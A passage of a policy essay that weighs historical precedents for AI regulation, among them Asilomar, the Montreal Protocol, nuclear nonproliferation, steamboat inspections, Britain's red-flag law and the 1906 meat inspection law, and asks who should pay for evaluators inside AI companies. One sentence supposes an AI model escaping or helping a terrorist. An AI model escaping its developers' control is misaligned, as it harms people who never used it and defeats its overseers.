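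Nvidia, which supplies chips to many AI developers, might have some of the power that Cohen and Boyer had as suppliers in 1974. But Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter calling for a pause, while Nvidia's profits depend on selling more chips.

DuPont wanted an international limit on CFCs because an American limit alone would have helped its European competitors. American AI companies have the same worry about China. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. The Montreal Protocol also used trade to press outsiders to join, but countries that did could trade freely in CFCs with other members. If export controls remain whether or not China cooperates, they give it no reason to sign. They also raise costs for Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which makes it hard to separate security from commercial advantage. The United States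 and China have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

At the White House, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emphasized the need for public confidence in AI. Airline executives had the same concern in the 1920s, but unsafe planes mainly endangered people who had chosen to fly. An AI model that escapes or helps a terrorist may hurt people who have never used it. Its paying customers might still be satisfied, so their demand for assurance may not protect everyone else. People who live near chemical plants have a similar problem.

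### How others have used the histories

In 2015, Katja Grace studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, to find out whether it was a precedent for dealing with a technology's dangers well in advance. She found that the biologists had been worried about fairly immediate hazards, so their success was limited evidence about preparing for distant ones. This difference from AI was important in 2015, but it is less important now that developers are asking for rules on models they already have or expect to build soon.

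Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because influential people were already drawing on those histories. He thinks none of them fits AI perfectly. If dangerous AI requires great resources and equipment that governments can monitor, he favors an international system like the nuclear one. If it is dangerous but widely accessible, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. AI that poses little risk could be governed like the Internet. As training costs fall, the nuclear example would therefore fit a given AI model less well, and the genetic engineering example would fit it better.

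The nuclear history is encouraging because the weapons spread to fewer countries than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that up to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built or acquired any. However, governments were negotiating about their own arsenals, so this history offers little guidance on how to interpret a company's request for regulation.

Lindsey uses older steamboat laws to criticize SB 1047. Congress first required steamboat inspections in 1838, but it didn't define what made a boiler safe and left the job to local inspectors with no central supervision. It added detailed standards in 1852, after a wreck on the Hudson killed at least 70 people, and a national inspection service in 1871. Lindsey concludes that AI needs precise rules and a central regulator with technical knowledge.

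Lindsey's other main example shows how precise rules can become outdated. From 1865 British law required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and it set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote the law with heavy steam engines in mind, but it also applied to the much lighter motor cars of the 1890s. Lindsey proposes letting an expert regulator revise the details, much as the NIH did with its guidelines. He does not try to prove the common claim that the law made Britain lose its lead in cars.

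The 1906 federal meat inspection law is closer to the AI companies' requests, because large producers came to support it. Chicago's big meatpackers opposed inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged public trust in their products, then backed it on condition that taxpayers paid. Lindsey argues that this subsidized the large packers while the cost of complying burdened smaller ones, though he relies heavily on two writers who emphasize the packers' influence.

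Any law that puts evaluators inside AI companies will have to settle the same question of who pays. If each developer paid $10 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. If taxpayers paid, small developers would avoid the fee, but the largest companies would get public reassurance about their products for free.
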